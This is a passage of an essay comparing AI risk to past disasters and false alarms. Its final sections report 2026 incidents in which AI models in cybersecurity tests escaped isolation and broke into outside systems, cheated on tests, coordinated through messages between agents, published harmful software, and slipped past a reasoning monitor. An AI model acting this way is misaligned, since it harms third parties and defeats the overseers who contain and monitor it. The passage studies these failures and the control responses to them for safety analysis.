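Quintin Pope rejects comparisons of this kind in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky wants AI researchers to adopt the "security mindset" of computer security experts, who expect someone to find and exploit any flaw. Pope answers that machine learning is unlike computer security, as are most fields, including child-rearing. Critics of the rocket comparison add that doubling a model's size or training data often produces a working model, while doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks might make it explode. Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, can also often keep working after losing some of their parts, unlike an aircraft.

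One reply is that the comparison is about the rocket's course, not its ability to fly. A rocket that fires its engine twice as hard as planned during a manoeuvre will miss the Moon unless it can correct its course. An accident described by Grey and Segerie supports both sides. While training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured what it should have discouraged. The model still wrote fluently, but its output was as offensive as possible. The error changed the model's aim without removing its ability, which fits the reply. But the researchers, who had been asleep during the training, found the problem when it finished, and it did no lasting damage.

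### Correcting AI in use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to be able to keep making such corrections. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a tool that will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and adapt when something goes wrong. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, if governments restricted powerful AI to a few companies, everyone would depend on those companies' defences.

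Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, so governments will have to react to effects that nobody foresaw, and can't rely on forecasts or try to prevent all harm. Yudkowsky's complaint about box-cutters is similar, since both sides distrust plans that guard only against the danger someone has pictured, but they disagree about whether people will get the chance to react. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, considers why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Unless that changes, adapting to AI as it is used may work less well in practice than in theory.

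*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. The objection is sound, because a technology can spread slowly and still do a new kind of harm. But it doesn't show that AI can do such harm, and the essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons.

To find out what divides optimists and pessimists about existential risk, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. In about 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other, mainly because the speakers disagreed about forecasts and causes.

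One pair of podcast guests in the study, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do in 2024. But LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and said that an existential risk allows no second chance. Past accidents can't settle this disagreement, because people recovered from all of them. The podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but the study helps show where new evidence would matter.

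The reactor comparison has its own weakness. Before they started the first reactor in 1942, physicists knew which quantity to measure and roughly where the safe margin ended. Nobody has an equation that shows where AI's safe margin ends, or whether it has one. Defenders of the comparison can answer that a reactor is more dangerous to run without gauges than with them, but this assumes that AI, like a reactor, has a threshold to cross, which is the point in dispute.

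### Warnings that came to nothing

People who think the danger is exaggerated instead compare warnings about AI to past false alarms, such as the year 2000 problem. They often cite GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 without releasing the full model, because people might use it to produce misleading text. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and no disaster followed.

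OpenAI later attributed this caution to an outdated view of how AI would develop. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who once led the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He thought its new account favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Lund described much the same burden of proof after the Challenger teleconference. Brundage also objected to outcome bias, arguing that an immediate release would probably have been fine but that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in early 2019.

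Past false alarms are still some evidence against later warnings. Suppose someone has no idea how often warnings about AI come true, and then sees ten in a row fail. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, they should put the chance that the next one is right at 1 in 12. That is lower than the 1 in 2 they started with, but far too high to ignore if the warning concerns a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the warnings are alike. The harmless release of GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs, is weak evidence that releasing a model able to break into computers would be safe.

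Opponents of precaution also use the nuclear comparison. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed excessive precaution for the halt in building nuclear plants. Coal causes far more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so this caution may have killed people. However, American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, partly because of cost and weak demand. The comparison is still a fair reminder to count the harm done by caution. But the worst nuclear power accidents left most of humanity unharmed, so they are a poor guide to how much caution extinction would justify.

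### Deciding whether an old incident applies

Choosing between these analogies requires a way to judge whether an old case applies to a new one. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) studied how people make this judgment on a smaller scale. They built software that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product, then asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to assess a product with it and explain their thinking.

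The participants looked for specific similarities. They asked who could be harmed, which laws applied, what safeguards were in place and whether the product handled data in the same way. One said that an incident involving data used without permission wouldn't apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. A case from another field could still be useful. For a digital wallet, the software picked an incident in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations, because a wallet could leak private information too.

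Tang and colleagues conclude that an old incident is useful if someone can explain why the same failure could arise again. Their software only partly reflects this conclusion. In the original version, sharing a type of technology raised an incident's relevance score more than sharing any other category. After they added 13 features based on the participants' comments, technology ranked third and the way the failure happened ranked tenth. These weights reflect a language model's relevance ratings, not a record of which failures recurred.

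The participants rated their risk assessments higher after using the software and felt more confident in them. The study had no control group, so the extra time they spent thinking could explain both changes. Nobody checked whether the new assessments predicted real failures, so the added confidence may be unfounded. The products were ordinary apps, so the study can't show how well people would judge an unprecedented danger.

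Still, the participants' questions are the right ones to ask about Challenger. The launch decision is a useful precedent for an AI company whose staff must prove that a test is dangerous before managers will stop it. It is much less useful for a company whose safety team can stop a test on its own authority, even if both companies build the same kind of model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they gained access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot", reports that the models were largely trying to cheat on the test and obtained a limited amount of private data.

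Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly. In the worst case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

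The incidents did real harm to the organisations whose systems the models entered, so for those organisations they were accidents rather than near misses. They were near misses of a global catastrophe only if something similar could have led to one. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, thinks it could. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes about 700 separate AI agents working together on the attack, and judges that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She says it may be the last clear warning, because future agents could hide their tracks better.

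Nobody can measure "halfway" here, though, because the remaining steps have never happened. The Challenger estimate had the same problem, since no eroded backup O-ring had ever failed. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the OpenAI incident as mainly a failure of containment and thinks long-established security practices still decide how such cases end. Experts quoted in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) also disagreed. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology feared that a swarm of agents might attack hospitals next time, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk was overhyped relative to its likelihood.

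The companies' own findings give each side some support. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested the models with the standard instructions and software from its public product, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, which fits McKerchar's view. But one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the company's worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated, a kind of failure that a door lock can't have.

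In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Its researchers had replayed the worst incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still stressed that each model had worked alone, stayed on its assigned exercise and made no attempt to hide what it did. Anthropic's incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a path to catastrophe than OpenAI's.

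Researchers can rerun an AI incident to see how often a model fails, which NASA couldn't do with the Challenger launch. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the figures may not hold in the real world.

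Anthropic could also count the uneventful cases, which studies of disasters usually lack. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to break-ins. If some runs had no working connection, the rate among the others must be higher. Even a low rate per run can produce many incidents when a company runs millions of tests.

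#### Hindsight about the incidents

The incidents have already prompted the kind of judgment Yudkowsky described. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply unplugged the internet. OpenAI had left an indirect connection so the models could install software they needed. Full isolation would probably have prevented this incident with modest drawbacks, but it wouldn't have stopped a model from misbehaving on systems it was allowed to use.

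OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signs should have prompted a faster response. To judge whether it was careless, we would need to know how many other alerts looked equally serious in May, but its summary doesn't give that number. There were other warnings in the industry too. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the research organisation METR had already documented 44 cases in May in which AI agents deliberately acted against their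 users' intentions.

OpenAI adds that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But for its investigation, it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches the last incident may miss a different one, so a fairer test would use incidents its designers hadn't seen.

The public record is also thinner than the one for Challenger. The Rogers Commission worked for about four months. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although they say they noted everything important to their conclusions that the company removed. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

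Some of OpenAI's changes go beyond the fault that caused the incident. It put its largest planned training run on hold, and now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models can use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers were asked to prove that the launch was unsafe. How much the rule slows work will depend largely on how many of these alerts are false.
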